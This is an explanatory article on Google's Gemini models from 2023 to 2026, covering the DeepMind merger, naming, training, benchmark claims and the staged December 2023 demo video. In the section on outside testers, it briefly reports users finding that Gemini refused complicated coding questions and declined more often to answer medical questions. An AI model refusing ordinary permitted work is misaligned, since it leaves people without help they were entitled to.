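# Google's Gemini models, 2023 to 2026: how they were built, released, run and documented

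## What is Gemini, and why did Google put its AI work into one program?

Gemini is a family of AI models that Google has developed since 2023, and also the name of the chatbot that runs on them. The models read and write text and code, and also work with images, sound and video. Google announced the first version in December 2023, a year after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. By December 2026 the family had reached its fourth generation, Gemini 4. Its main competitors are OpenAI's GPT models and the Claude models of Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees started in 2021.

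Google created Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Gemini, in April 2023 by merging two research groups. Gemini was its first large project, and the first models appeared a few months later.

### How a language model comes about

A large language model is a program that predicts text using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in a sequence of tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write an answer, the software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the calculation again.

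A model's context window is the number of tokens it can take into account at once. Gemini 1.0 had a window of 32,000 tokens, or about 24,000 English words. Gemini 4 Neon, from November 2026, has a window of one million tokens. Gemini models are also multimodal, so a single sequence can contain pictures and sound as well as words.

The parameters get their values in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of material. The training software compares each prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. For the first generation, Google's Gemini Team used web documents, books, code, images, audio and video, according to its technical report *Gemini* (2023). The team filtered out low-quality and harmful material and, towards the end of the run, raised the share of data from the fields that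 mattered most to it. Pre-training took weeks even for the mid-sized model of that generation.

After pre-training alone, a model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. Post-training, the second stage, is a much smaller round of training that corrects this, typically using examples of good answers and judgements about which of two answers is better. The same pre-trained model can go through post-training more than once, for different purposes. The Gemini Team made one set of variants for Google's chatbot and another for outside developers.

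Google made Gemini Nano, its model for phones, by distilling a larger model. In distillation, a small model learns to reproduce a large model's outputs instead of learning only from raw text. These outputs can hold more information than the text because the large model gives a probability for every possible next token, while the text shows only the one its author chose. The two 2023 versions of Nano had 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters. Google stored each parameter in four bits, so the models took up about 0.9 and 1.6 gigabytes, small enough to fit in a phone's memory.

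### Why Google merged its two laboratories

Google already had language models in early 2023. It had presented LaMDA, a model for conversation, in 2021 but had not released it to the public, partly because it might spread false information. After ChatGPT drew a mass audience at the end of 2022, Google responded with Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA and opened to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023. A stronger model, PaLM 2, was almost ready. But the people who could build PaLM 2's successor were split between two organisations that both had groups working on language models: Google Brain, a team inside Google Research, and DeepMind, a London laboratory founded in 2010. Jeff Dean, one of Gemini's two technical leads, said the project began because "we wanted to bring our teams working on language modeling closer together" (Google, 2024). On 20 April 2023 Google combined the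 two organisations as Google DeepMind, whose first task was to build a series of powerful multimodal models. Three weeks later, at its annual developer conference, Google moved Bard onto PaLM 2 and used the same keynote to announce the joint model, Gemini, which was still in training (Google, 2023).

Alba and Love (2023), writing for Bloomberg in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind. In *Google DeepMind*, Google's chief executive, Pichai, and the head of DeepMind, Hassabis, spoke to employees of faster progress and safer systems and did not mention OpenAI. The two accounts are compatible, since Hassabis (2023) wrote in *Announcing Google DeepMind* that the work called for greater speed and simpler decision-making, as one would expect from a company that felt its rivals were moving faster.

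### One line of models for many products

Under the unified program, one line of models supplies most of the Google products that need a general-purpose model. The most visible is the Gemini app, a chatbot called Bard until February 2024. Google Search uses Gemini models in AI Mode, which gives users a written answer and lets them ask further questions. Nano runs directly on Android phones. Outside programmers pay per token to use the Gemini API, which lets their software send requests to a model and get replies. Google Cloud offers the models to businesses that build on its computers.

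This gives a new model a very large audience. At the May 2023 conference, Google said it had 15 products with more than half a billion users each, six of them with more than two billion. OpenAI had one popular chatbot and no comparable range of products. Google took some time to use this advantage fully. Gemini 3, released in November 2025, was its first new model to reach Search on the day of release, according to Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. The model also became available that day in the app, the developer channels, Google Cloud and Antigravity, a new Google tool for writing software with AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps).

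Users of different products may get models of different sizes or with different post-training, and some versions go only to approved customers. *Google models*, a Google Cloud catalogue from late November 2026, includes editions of the largest Gemini 4 models for defensive cybersecurity that are available only to customers Google has put on a list. Google still offered separate models for video (Veo) and music (Lyria) that autumn, and it publishes a family called Gemma, whose parameters anyone can download. Image generation has moved further into Gemini. Google's developer guide of October 2026 marked the company's older image model, Imagen 4, as shut down and listed several Gemini image models, nicknamed Nano Banana, as current.

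Pichai and Hassabis argued that pooling resources in one team, backed by the company's computing power, would let it move significantly faster than two. In the first generation, the models shared a multimodal body of training data and ran on chips Google designed. Google also used the larger models to train Nano, the smallest, so money spent on the largest model improved the smallest too.

However, a single program has many internal stakeholders. A search engine needs answers that are fast and very cheap because it gives so many of them. Business customers want a model that does not change after they have built software on it, while the phone team has a fixed amount of memory. A company that builds one model line for all of them has more people to satisfy before a release than a company with a chatbot and an API. The evidence that this slowed Google down is indirect. A year after the merger,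 Pichai was reorganising again, and in Google's *Building for our AI future* he gave faster decisions and smarter allocation of computing power as reasons for bringing more teams together. Google probably would not have reorganised twice in a year for the sake of speed unless its decisions were slow. But the unified program released four Gemini 4 models within seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, so the structure does not always cause delays.

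### What the names mean

"Gemini" is Latin for "twins", a reference to the two laboratories. According to Google, Dean disliked the working title, Titan, and proposed "Gemini" instead. The name also refers to Project Gemini, the 1960s NASA program that prepared the way for the Moon landings.

A model's full name gives a generation number and, up to Gemini 3, a tier. The tier indicates size, speed and price.

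| Tier | Intended use | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra | The hardest tasks, at the highest cost | No Ultra model since 1.0; the word now names a subscription |
| Pro | Demanding work such as long reasoning and coding | Newest version: 3.1 Pro |
| Flash | Fast and cheaper general use | Newest version: 3.8 Flash |
| Flash-Lite | Simple tasks in very large numbers, at the lowest price | Newest version: 3.5 Flash-Lite |
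| Nano | Work on the phone itself | Nano 4, first offered as a preview in April 2026 |

Version numbers are not a reliable way to compare models from different tiers, because Google updates each tier on its own schedule. By September 2026, Flash had reached 3.8 while Pro was still at 3.1. Within a tier, a higher number means a later model, but it doesn't show how much changed. Google built Gemini 3 Pro from scratch, for example, but developed 3.1 Pro from 3 Pro. Nano has diverged from the other tiers since the first generation. 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026) describes two versions, Fast and Full, which Google built on small models from the downloadable Gemma family.

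With Gemini 4, Google switched to naming its models after chemical elements. It released Argon at the end of September 2026, and Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon in November. Their rank follows neither the order of release nor the periodic table. Argon was the first flagship, meaning the most capable general model of its generation. Google then developed Carbon from Argon, and Carbon replaced it as the flagship. Google Cloud recommends Carbon for deep work in fields such as finance, law and science, and Hydrogen for everyday tasks where speed matters. *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026) places Neon between those two in the line-up. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), by Google's chief AI architect, presents Neon as a model for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost.

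Neon's middle position reflects its price rather than its test results. It costs $3 per million input tokens, compared with a standard price of $4 for Carbon, but it scored one point higher than Carbon in a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

Google may be keeping its old tiers behind the new names. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (2026), in *Google Gemini 4新模型代號曝光！命名來自元素週期表；傳籌備Ultra旗艦模型*, reported on leaked code that sorts models into Flash-Lite, Flash and Pro and puts Argon, Carbon and Neon in the Pro class. The code also has an entry for a Gemini 4 Ultra, which could be a new flagship or a reference to the Ultra subscription. Google has not confirmed any of this.

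### Previews, benchmarks and model cards

Google often lets the public use a model before calling it finished. Its developer guide describes several stages. Google releases experimental models to collect feedback and may withdraw them at any time. They are usually unsuitable for software that customers depend on. A preview model may be used in such software, and Google normally charges for it, but it may have tighter usage limits and Google may retire it with two weeks' notice. A stable model usually no longer changes. Google Cloud calls this last stage general availability, which implies that Google supports the model for commercial use.

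The difference matters because a Gemini model can remain a preview until Google shuts it down, as Gemini 3 Pro did. Its successor, 3.1 Pro, came out in February 2026 and was still a preview in late November. Argon's release moved faster. A limited group of organisations had access from 30 September, and two weeks later Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

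Most claims about how good a model is rest on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that different models can be compared on the same test. The scores are easy to distort, because a model can score well by recall if the test questions, or text very close to them, were in its training data. The Gemini Team gave an example using HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the sensible continuation of a short passage. After a hundred extra training steps on website extracts that corresponded to the benchmark's practice material, Gemini Ultra scored 96.0%, above the 92.3% that the team measured for OpenAI's GPT-4. The team took this as a sign that results depend heavily on what goes into the training data, and it called for tests with no leaked material.

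A model's score also depends on its settings. Neon has four levels of "thinking", Google's word for the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Google's published score of 61 for Neon in the Artificial Analysis ranking is for the highest and most expensive level.

Developers also report benchmark results in model cards, short documents that describe a model, how they tested it and what limits they found. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* defines these as "simple, structured overviews" of a model's design and evaluation. One card can cover several related models, as it does for the four speech models of Gemini 3.8. Google DeepMind lists no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, noting in a footnote that Google released it only as an experimental model.

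## How was Gemini 1.0 built, and did it beat GPT-4?

Google announced Gemini 1.0 on 6 December 2023 in three sizes, Ultra (the flagship), Pro (mid-sized) and Nano (for phones). OpenAI's GPT-4 had been the strongest model on the market since March, and Google claimed that Ultra beat it. On text, the evidence shows only that Ultra was about as good as GPT-4, and which model scored higher depended on how testers prompted them. Ultra had a clearer lead on images and video, but the evidence for that lead comes from Google's own tests.

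### One network for text, pictures and sound

*Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) describes the usual way to build a multimodal model as training separate components and then joining them. DeepMind built Flamingo this way in 2022. Its developers took an image encoder and a language model that were already trained, and trained only the new layers that connected them. The language model had learned only from text before images were added.

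Google trained Gemini on text, images, audio and video together from the start of pre-training. An encoder turns a picture into a series of vectors, which are lists of numbers like those the network uses for words. Pictures and words can then alternate in one sequence, and the same parameters process both. In one example from the technical report *Gemini*, a user sends photographs of an omelette cooking in a pan, asks aloud whether it is ready, and gets the reply that the eggs are still runny.

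The "natively multimodal" description has limits. Gemini receives sound as features computed by Google's Universal Speech Model, a separate speech system, so it did not learn to process audio from raw recordings alone. These features do keep nuances that a written transcript would lose. Gemini processes video as a series of still frames. In its video tests, Google gave the model 16 evenly spaced frames per clip, or about one every 38 seconds for a ten-minute video. The technical report also describes Gemini producing images, but Ultra's model card lists only text as output.

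Pichai and Hassabis wrote that native training made Gemini "far better than existing multimodal models" at understanding mixed inputs. The high image and video scores fit that claim, but they could also come from scale or better data. Google did not publish a comparison with a stitched-together model of the same size trained on the same data.

### A window of 32,768 tokens

Gemini 1.0 is a transformer, the standard network design for language models. To compute the next token, a transformer compares the current position with all earlier ones. For each token, it stores "keys", which it uses to find matches for later tokens, and "values", the information it retrieves from those matches. Many units called attention heads do this in parallel, and each head normally has its own keys and values. With tens of thousands of tokens, the keys and values take up a lot of memory, and the chip has to read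 them all again for each new token.

Google shrank the store of keys and values with multi-query attention, in which all heads in a layer share one set. A layer with 16 heads, for example, would need a sixteenth of the space. Each head still has its own queries, but sharing keys and values can reduce the model's quality somewhat.

To check whether Ultra used its whole context window, the Gemini Team placed key-value pairs at the beginning of the text, added long filler, and asked for the value for one of the keys. Ultra answered correctly 98% of the time across the full length. This shows that the model could find a planted item, which is easier than reasoning over a long document. Gemini 1.5 soon followed with a much longer window.

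### Training across several data centres

Google trained the family on its own chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). It trained Ultra on a large fleet of TPUv4 chips spread over several data centres and grouped into "SuperPods" of 4,096. Google split the model's calculations across the chips within each SuperPod. Different SuperPods processed different portions of the training data, then combined their results so that every copy of the model made the same adjustment before the next step.

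In such a synchronous run, one broken chip can hold up all the others, and failures become more frequent as chips are added. Training software usually saves the model's state to storage periodically and restarts from the last saved copy after a failure, losing the work done since. Google kept extra copies of the state in the memory of running machines and recovered directly from an intact copy. It also kept spare chips in each SuperPod. According to *Gemini*, the share of time spent on useful new training steps in the largest job rose from 85% to 97%.

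Some faults are harder to notice because a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error. Google expected this "silent data corruption" to affect training every week or two. Its engineers made the run deterministic, so the same inputs always gave exactly the same outputs. They could then repeat a suspicious calculation and trace any difference to the faulty machine.

The Gemini Team chose the amount of training text for the largest models by a published rule for getting the best model out of a fixed amount of computation. It trained the smaller models on far more tokens than that rule recommends, which makes training less efficient but produces a better model at a size that takes less computation to run. The two versions of Nano still fell well short of Pro. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing yields 25%, the smaller Nano scored 45.9%, the larger 55.8%, and Pro 71.8%.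 Google did not disclose the size of Pro or Ultra, or how much computation it used to train them.

In post-training, Google used human raters' comparisons of answers to train a reward model, which predicts which answers raters would prefer. Google then used reinforcement learning to adjust Gemini towards answers that the reward model scored highly. It also trained the models to make fewer factual errors. Pro's rate of inaccurate answers fell from 6.7% to 3.8% on an internal test, and the share of unanswerable questions to which it responded that it could not answer rose from zero to 69%.

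### AlphaCode 2: a million attempts at one problem

Google also built a system for programming contests on top of Pro. Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes how it gets from a problem to a solution:

1. Several versions of Pro, trained further on about 15,000 contest problems and 30 million human solutions, write up to a million programs for the problem. Random variation in the settings keeps the programs diverse.
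2. The system runs each program on the example test that comes with the problem. About 95% fail or do not compile, which leaves some 50,000.
3. It runs these on new test inputs, groups programs that behave alike, and keeps the ten largest groups.
4. Another version of Pro estimates how likely each program is to be correct. The system submits the best one from each group, up to ten in all.

AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 problems from 12 contests on the website Codeforces, while the first AlphaCode solved 25%. Google DeepMind estimated that this result would beat 85% of participants. AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 programs per problem to match the first version's performance with a million, so most of the progress came from the better model rather than more attempts.

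AlphaCode 2's result is weak evidence of how well Pro works as a chatbot, because users get one attempt rather than a million. The method also needs an example test to filter out bad programs, and most programming work does not come with one. Google DeepMind itself called the system too costly to operate at scale. By September 2025, a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had performed at gold-medal level in the world finals of university competitive programming (Google DeepMind, 2025).

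### Where the 90% on MMLU came from

The main claim for Ultra also relied on repeated attempts, though only 32 of them. Ultra scored 90.04% on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test of 14,042 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from mathematics to law. The test's creators had estimated that human experts would score 89.8%, and Pichai and Hassabis called Ultra the first model to outperform human experts on it.

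In the usual "5-shot" version of the exam, the model sees five solved examples and then answers directly. Ultra's 90.04% came from a method that the Gemini Team had devised, called uncertainty-routed chain of thought:

1. The model answers the question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time. The software picks tokens with some randomness, so the answers can differ.
2. The software counts the votes for A, B, C and D.
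3. If agreement on the leading option is above a threshold, that option becomes the final answer.
4. If not, the software ignores the vote and takes the model's single most likely answer, given without written reasoning.

The team set the threshold separately for each model, using a set of questions reserved for such choices, and did not publish the values. Suppose the threshold is 20 votes. If 24 of the 32 attempts arrive at B, the final answer is B. If only 12 arrive at B and the others are spread over the remaining options, the model's direct answer is used instead. That answer could be C, even though B had the most votes.

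An appendix to *Gemini* lists both models' results by method. The last row adds the standard test, for which Google used OpenAI's published figure for GPT-4.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Single most likely answer | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Majority of 32 reasoned answers | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| Majority of 32, with fallback | 90.0% | 87.3% |
| Standard 5-shot test | 83.7% | 86.4% |

Ultra beat GPT-4 under only one of the four methods. The fallback to a direct answer added five points to Ultra's score and none to GPT-4's. Assuming the first three rows draw on the same answers, the combined method differs from a plain majority vote only on questions where the 32 attempts disagreed. To add five points, Ultra's direct answers must have been right on about 700 more of those questions than its reasoned ones. So when Ultra was unsure, writing out its reasoning often replaced a correct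 direct answer with a wrong one.

The method is legitimate, and Google applied it to GPT-4 as well. But it takes roughly 33 times as much computation per question, and ordinary users did not get their answers this way. Google's Gemini web page was less careful than its technical report. It put Ultra's 90.0% beside GPT-4's 86.4%, a 5-shot result, and mentioned the different prompting techniques in a footnote. When GPT-4 used Ultra's method too, Ultra's lead was 2.7 points instead of 3.6.

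Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner and investor, responded the same month. Its *Steering at the Frontier* reported that GPT-4 reached 89.1% with Medprompt, a prompting method that combines the answers from several calls to the model. An extended version, which also used simpler prompts and the model's confidence in each candidate answer, reached 90.10%, beating Ultra by 0.06 points, or about eight questions. Microsoft had an obvious interest in the result, and outside customers could not yet get the confidence scores that the extended version used. Still, the result showed that a few days' work on prompts could erase a lead of this size. Such techniques later mattered less. *From Medprompt to o1*, a later Microsoft study of medical questions, found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, without any special prompting, largely outperformed GPT-4 with Medprompt.

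### Errors in the exam itself

Six months after the launch, it became clear that MMLU contained too many errors to settle such narrow contests. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors. Some questions have no correct option or more than one, some are too unclear to answer, and others have a wrong answer key. In virology, 57% of the checked questions were faulty, including one whose listed answer for preventing Ebola outbreaks is to send the American army to West Africa.

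If the same rate holds for the test questions, about 900 of them are flawed. Under Google's method, Ultra led GPT-4 by fewer than 400 questions and beat the human estimate by about 34. Flawed questions do not necessarily favour one model, but they can change the rankings. When Gema and colleagues removed the faulty virology questions, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model rose from 16th place to joint first in that subject. They did not test Ultra, so nobody knows whether it would gain or lose. In some subjects, models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, which may mean they had memorised the answer key.

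### The best result on 30 of 32 benchmarks

Google's second main claim was that Ultra beat the best previous results on 30 of 32 benchmarks: 10 of 12 for text, all nine for images, all six for video and all five for speech. But the five speech results came from Pro. Google had not tested Ultra on audio, so Ultra itself beat the previous best on 25 of 27 benchmarks.

The image count also depends on which models count as rivals. Google's older PaLI-X scored 86.1% on VQAv2, a test of questions about photographs, and 81.4% on a test of science diagrams, while Ultra scored 77.8% and 79.5%. Google had a reason to leave PaLI-X out, because it had received special training for each test and Ultra had not, but "best previous result" then means the best result by a general model.

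Ultra consistently beat GPT-4's image version. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, it scored 59.4% to GPT-4's 56.8%. With one attempt per question, though, GPT-4 did better in two of MMMU's six fields, business and science.

Most of Ultra's leads over GPT-4 on text benchmarks were small. It scored 53.2% to GPT-4's 52.9% on competition mathematics, and 83.6% to 83.1% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Ultra lost on two benchmarks. Google's PaLM 2 beat it at summarising articles in several languages, and GPT-4 beat it on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a text. With ten examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag and Ultra scored 87.8%.

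Ultra scored 87.8% after the Gemini Team had tried to remove benchmark material from its training data. With extra training on related web text it scored 96.0%, but that test gave it one example instead of ten, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a jump that large after so little training suggests that Ultra's loss had more to do with exposure to similar text than with common sense. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about its training data to show whether GPT-4 had seen such text. The finding also makes Ultra's narrow wins less convincing, since a difference in training data could easily produce a lead of half a percentage point.

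Google's coding comparison was out of date. It compared Ultra's score of 74.4% on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, with the 67.0% that OpenAI had published for GPT-4. By December 2023, OpenAI was selling a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo. Microsoft measured 87.8% for GPT-4 on the same tasks, using simple prompts.

### What testers outside Google found

Outsiders could not check Ultra's scores at launch because Google did not release the model until February 2024, but developers could use Pro from 13 December 2023. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (Akter, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested Pro and three competitors on ten datasets with identical prompts. Google had reported that Pro was better than GPT-3.5, OpenAI's cheaper model. The researchers, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, found Pro slightly worse than GPT-3.5 on every English-language task and far behind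 GPT-4 Turbo on most.

| Test | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 5-shot | 65.2% | 67.8% | 80.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 67.5% | 71.0% | 83.9% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.4% | 78.0% | 92.7% |
| Python tasks (HumanEval) | 59.8% | 74.4% | 76.8% |

Pro did translate slightly better than GPT-3.5 Turbo into the languages it supported, and it also did better when an answer needed a very long chain of reasoning. Its weaknesses were partly related to format. On MMLU it chose option D far too often, which Akter and colleagues took as a sign that Google had not trained it much on multiple-choice questions. They also got a lower MMLU score for Pro than Google's 71.8%, which they attributed to the wording of the prompts. They ran their main tests with Google's safety filters off. With the filters on, Pro answered only 28% of MMLU's questions on human sexuality.

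These tests allow an indirect comparison with Ultra, Google's largest model. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 Turbo matches the score that Google had reported for Ultra. The two sets of tests used different prompts, so the match does not prove that the models were equally good at coding. Google's comparison had listed GPT-3.5 at only 48.1%, so the result also shows how much OpenAI's models had improved on those figures.

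When Ultra came out in the paid service Gemini Advanced, most of the evidence was informal. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, had used it for more than a month before then. In *Google's Gemini Advanced*, published on One Useful Thing, he judged it clearly in GPT-4's class but not obviously better. He found GPT-4 better at using code and at some hard verbal tasks, and Gemini better at explanations and at bringing in images and search results.

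The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who preferred Gemini for his own everyday questions, collected other users' widely varying verdicts in *The Third Gemini*. One programmer reran a week of GPT-4 requests and preferred Gemini's answer in 22 of 26 cases, while another said Gemini refused complicated coding questions that GPT-4 solved. In Mowshowitz's two reader polls, one on general use and one on code, more people favoured GPT-4 than Gemini, but a majority considered Gemini at least roughly equal. The readers of one blog are not a representative sample, but their judgement agrees with Mollick's.

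GPT-4 also did better in a more formal test, *Comparison of Gemini Advanced and ChatGPT 4.0's Performances* (Gill, Tsai and colleagues, 2024), which used 259 practice questions for eye doctors. ChatGPT with GPT-4 got 57% right and Gemini Advanced 47%, while human users averaged 65%. Gemini also declined more often to answer at first. The researchers tested Gemini Advanced around May 2024 and did not record which model it was running, so the result may not apply to Ultra 1.0.

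Mollick wondered why Google, with all its resources, had come so close to GPT-4 without surpassing it. He thought the most likely explanation was that Google had trained Ultra to GPT-4's level and then stopped to release it, though he stressed that this was a guess. It is hard to check because Google did not publish Ultra's size or the amount of computation used to train it.

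## How was the December 2023 demo video made, and did it mislead?

Google launched Gemini 1.0 with a video called "Hands-on with Gemini: Interacting with multimodal AI", in which the model seems to watch and chat with a person who is drawing, pointing and playing games. That conversation never took place; Google's staff sent Gemini still pictures and typed questions, and added the voices afterwards. Gemini apparently did produce the answers, but people who watched only the video would have misunderstood how they could use the model and how much help it needed.

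### What viewers saw

Pixel Envy's *Google's Tricky Gemini Demo* describes the video's split screen, with the filmed scene on the left and Gemini's answers on the right. A human voice asks the questions and a synthetic voice replies.

Boing Boing's *Watch Google's Gemini AI show off its capabilities in mind-blowing demo* (2023) described the video on launch day. A person draws on a sticky note, and Gemini calls the drawing a squiggly line, then a bird and, once waves are added, a duck. The person then asks whether a blue rubber duck would float. Gemini says it isn't sure what the duck is made of, but when the duck squeaks, it says the duck will definitely float. Later Gemini proposes a geography game using a paper map, finds a paper ball under one of three shuffled cups, and recognises rock, paper, scissors. Boing Boing took the demo at face value and expected Gemini to overtake ChatGPT if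 the public version was this powerful.

Pichai shared the video on X, where his post passed seven million views within two days, according to Business Insider India's *Turns out Google's Gemini demo wasn't nearly as amazing as it seemed* (2023).

### Still frames and typed prompts

Google first filmed the hands, then sent Gemini still frames from the footage with typed prompts. For the finished video, it shortened Gemini's answers, cut the waiting time and had a person read out wording from the prompts. Chen (2023), a Google creative director, published some of the prompts in *How it's Made*, a post on the company's developer blog, the day the video was released.

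In the rock, paper, scissors scene, a hand silently makes three gestures and Gemini quickly names the game. Chen's post starts with a separate photograph of each gesture. When Chen asked Gemini what it saw, it described an open hand, "a person knocking on a wooden door" and two fingers that commonly stand for the number two. Chen then showed it all three gestures together and typed, "What do you think I'm doing? Hint: it's a game." Gemini gave the right answer.

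TechCrunch concluded that Gemini had to see all three gestures at once and needed the hint. The post doesn't quite prove that, since Chen asked a different question about the single photographs and included no attempt without the hint. But the hint makes the task much easier. Few games involve a fist, an open hand and two extended fingers, so the harder part is realising that the person is playing a game, which Gemini seems to do unaided in the video.

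The map scene differs even more from its published prompt. In the video, the person asks Gemini to come up with a game based on what it sees, and it suggests "guess the country". In Chen's post, the typed prompt already describes the game, in which Gemini thinks of a country and gives a clue that fits only that country, and the user points at a map. Chen also included an example with a clue for Greenland, a wrong guess (Canada) and a right one. Gemini then wrote a clue about kangaroos and koalas and, when shown photographs of a hand pointing at countries on the map, correctly judged Brazil wrong and Australia right. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* concluded that Gemini had not invented the game. Google may also have tried the open-ended question from the video, but Chen's post doesn't show it.

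The cup game needed the most preparation. Chen numbered the cups and wrote the ball's position as a short list, such as "empty, empty, ball". Chen then gave Gemini two example swaps, each with pictures, the numbers of the cups that changed places, and the updated list. Gemini correctly completed the same entries for a third swap. This required it to recognise which cups the hands were moving and apply the rule from the examples, but not to follow a hidden ball through moving footage. Chen admitted that Gemini sometimes failed, particularly when someone swapped two empty cups.

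The video also left out some of the help Gemini received in other scenes. The speaker asks only whether three drawings of the Sun, Saturn and the Earth are in the correct order, but the typed prompt added, "Consider the distance from the sun and explain your reasoning." According to the BBC, Gemini also received a typed explanation that the rubber duck squeaks when squeezed, rather than hearing the sound. Chen's post doesn't cover the drawing of the duck.

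Gemini 1.0 took in all video as still frames, so the demo's use of them is less misleading than it sounds. But the people making the demo could choose frames that showed the important moment clearly. They also decided when Gemini should answer, which an assistant watching a live scene has to determine itself.

### What Google disclosed, and where

Google disclosed how it made the video, but it put the most important information furthest from the video itself. *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry*, an analysis by the law firm Kelley Drye, lists the notices and where they appeared.

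| Place | What a viewer could learn there |
|---|---|
| Start of the video | Google had tested Gemini by "showing it a series of images" and had shortened the sequences |
| YouTube description, below the "more" button | Google had reduced the delays and shortened the answers |
| Developer post, linked from the description | For several scenes, Google had used still images and typed prompts, some with hints or worked examples |

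Even Chen's post didn't state that nobody had spoken to Gemini, so readers had to infer it. The post was a guide for developers who wanted to try similar prompts, and it covered only "some of the prompting approaches" behind the video.

Google confirmed this only after a journalist asked. The day after the launch, Olson's Bloomberg column *Google's Gemini looks remarkable, but it's still behind OpenAI* quoted a spokesperson who said Google had made the video by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". Olson objected that Google had seemed to promise a smooth spoken conversation with a model that watched and responded in real time. She also noticed that Google never named the version of Gemini in the video, which she thought was probably the still unreleased Ultra.

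Two scenes had impressed Olson, the cup game and one in which Gemini recognises a crab in an unfinished dot-to-dot picture. She thought they showed signs of reasoning that other models lacked. But for the cup game, Chen had given Gemini the rule and two solved examples.

### The criticism and Google's replies

Some Google employees raised concerns about the video, according to reports by Bloomberg and The Information that The Decoder summarised in *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023). One employee said the video gave an unrealistic picture of how easy it was to get impressive results from Gemini, and others shared jokes and memes about it. Eli Collins, a vice president of product at Google DeepMind, told Bloomberg that the duck-drawing demonstration was still at the research stage.

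TechCrunch called the video "faked" in its headline and kept the word after a Google spokesperson asked for a change. The article's writer would have accepted a label at the start describing the video as a stylised version of interactions that researchers had tested, but the title "Hands-on" implied more than that.

Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's technical leads, replied on X that the prompts and outputs were real, though shortened. He added that the video illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like" and that Google had made it to inspire developers. He also posted a clip of Gemini answering the planets question without the typed reference to the Sun. TheWrap's *Google's Gemini Marketing Trick* took the clip as evidence that short prompts could work as well as the long ones in Chen's post. But some of the help had moved from the question to an earlier instruction that Gemini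 was an expert on planets and should consider the order of the objects in the picture. Android Authority's *Google's Gemini AI is impressive, but that viral demo isn't completely real* (2023) reported that the clip also showed typed text, a still image and a wait of four to five seconds.

Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of Bard, went further than Vinyals. *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* (Robison, 2023) reports that she called the video "completely real" at a Fortune conference on 11 December. She reasoned that the prompts and responses were real and that Google had disclosed the shortening. Neither reason addresses Olson's complaint, which was about the spoken, real-time conversation.

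### Real answers, staged conversation

The answers probably did come from Gemini. Even TechCrunch accepted that, and nobody has produced evidence that Google made one up. But the published prompts don't prove that every line is genuine. In Chen's post, Gemini's answer to the hand gestures is "You're playing rock, paper, scissors." In the video, it first says, "I know what you're doing!" Shortening the answer wouldn't explain the extra sentence, so either Google used a different attempt, which is plausible because a model's wording varies between runs, or someone rewrote the line. The video also doesn't show how often Gemini failed. Assembly's *Google Faces Backlash for Fabricating AI Interactivity* describes it as an edited collection of successful responses.

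The interaction in the video was not real. A reader of Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* (2023) offered a better defence than Google's executives did, arguing that Google had left out only the speech recognition and the automatic capture of frames, while Gemini still did the reasoning. That is a fair point about the planets, where there was little extra wording, but not about the map game, where the typed instructions supplied the idea credited to Gemini. Speed also matters in a conversation, and an assistant that takes five seconds to comment on each new line of a drawing is a different product from the one in the video.

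SiliconANGLE's *Google draws criticism for demo video* (2023) pointed out that people who watched the video without opening its description could not have told how Google made it. Several professional observers misread it too. TechCrunch's writer had doubted that Google could ship a serious competitor and became less sceptical after watching. Pixel Envy's writer had seen the notice about reduced delays and took the video for a real session, sped up. That was a natural reading, because the notice implied that a real conversation had taken place.

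TechSpot's *Outcry ensues after Google edits Gemini AI demo video* doubted that Google was trying very hard to deceive anyone, citing the disclaimer and Chen's post. Both are evidence against a deliberate cover-up, but they don't make the video accurate. One more sentence on the opening screen would have fixed most of the problem.

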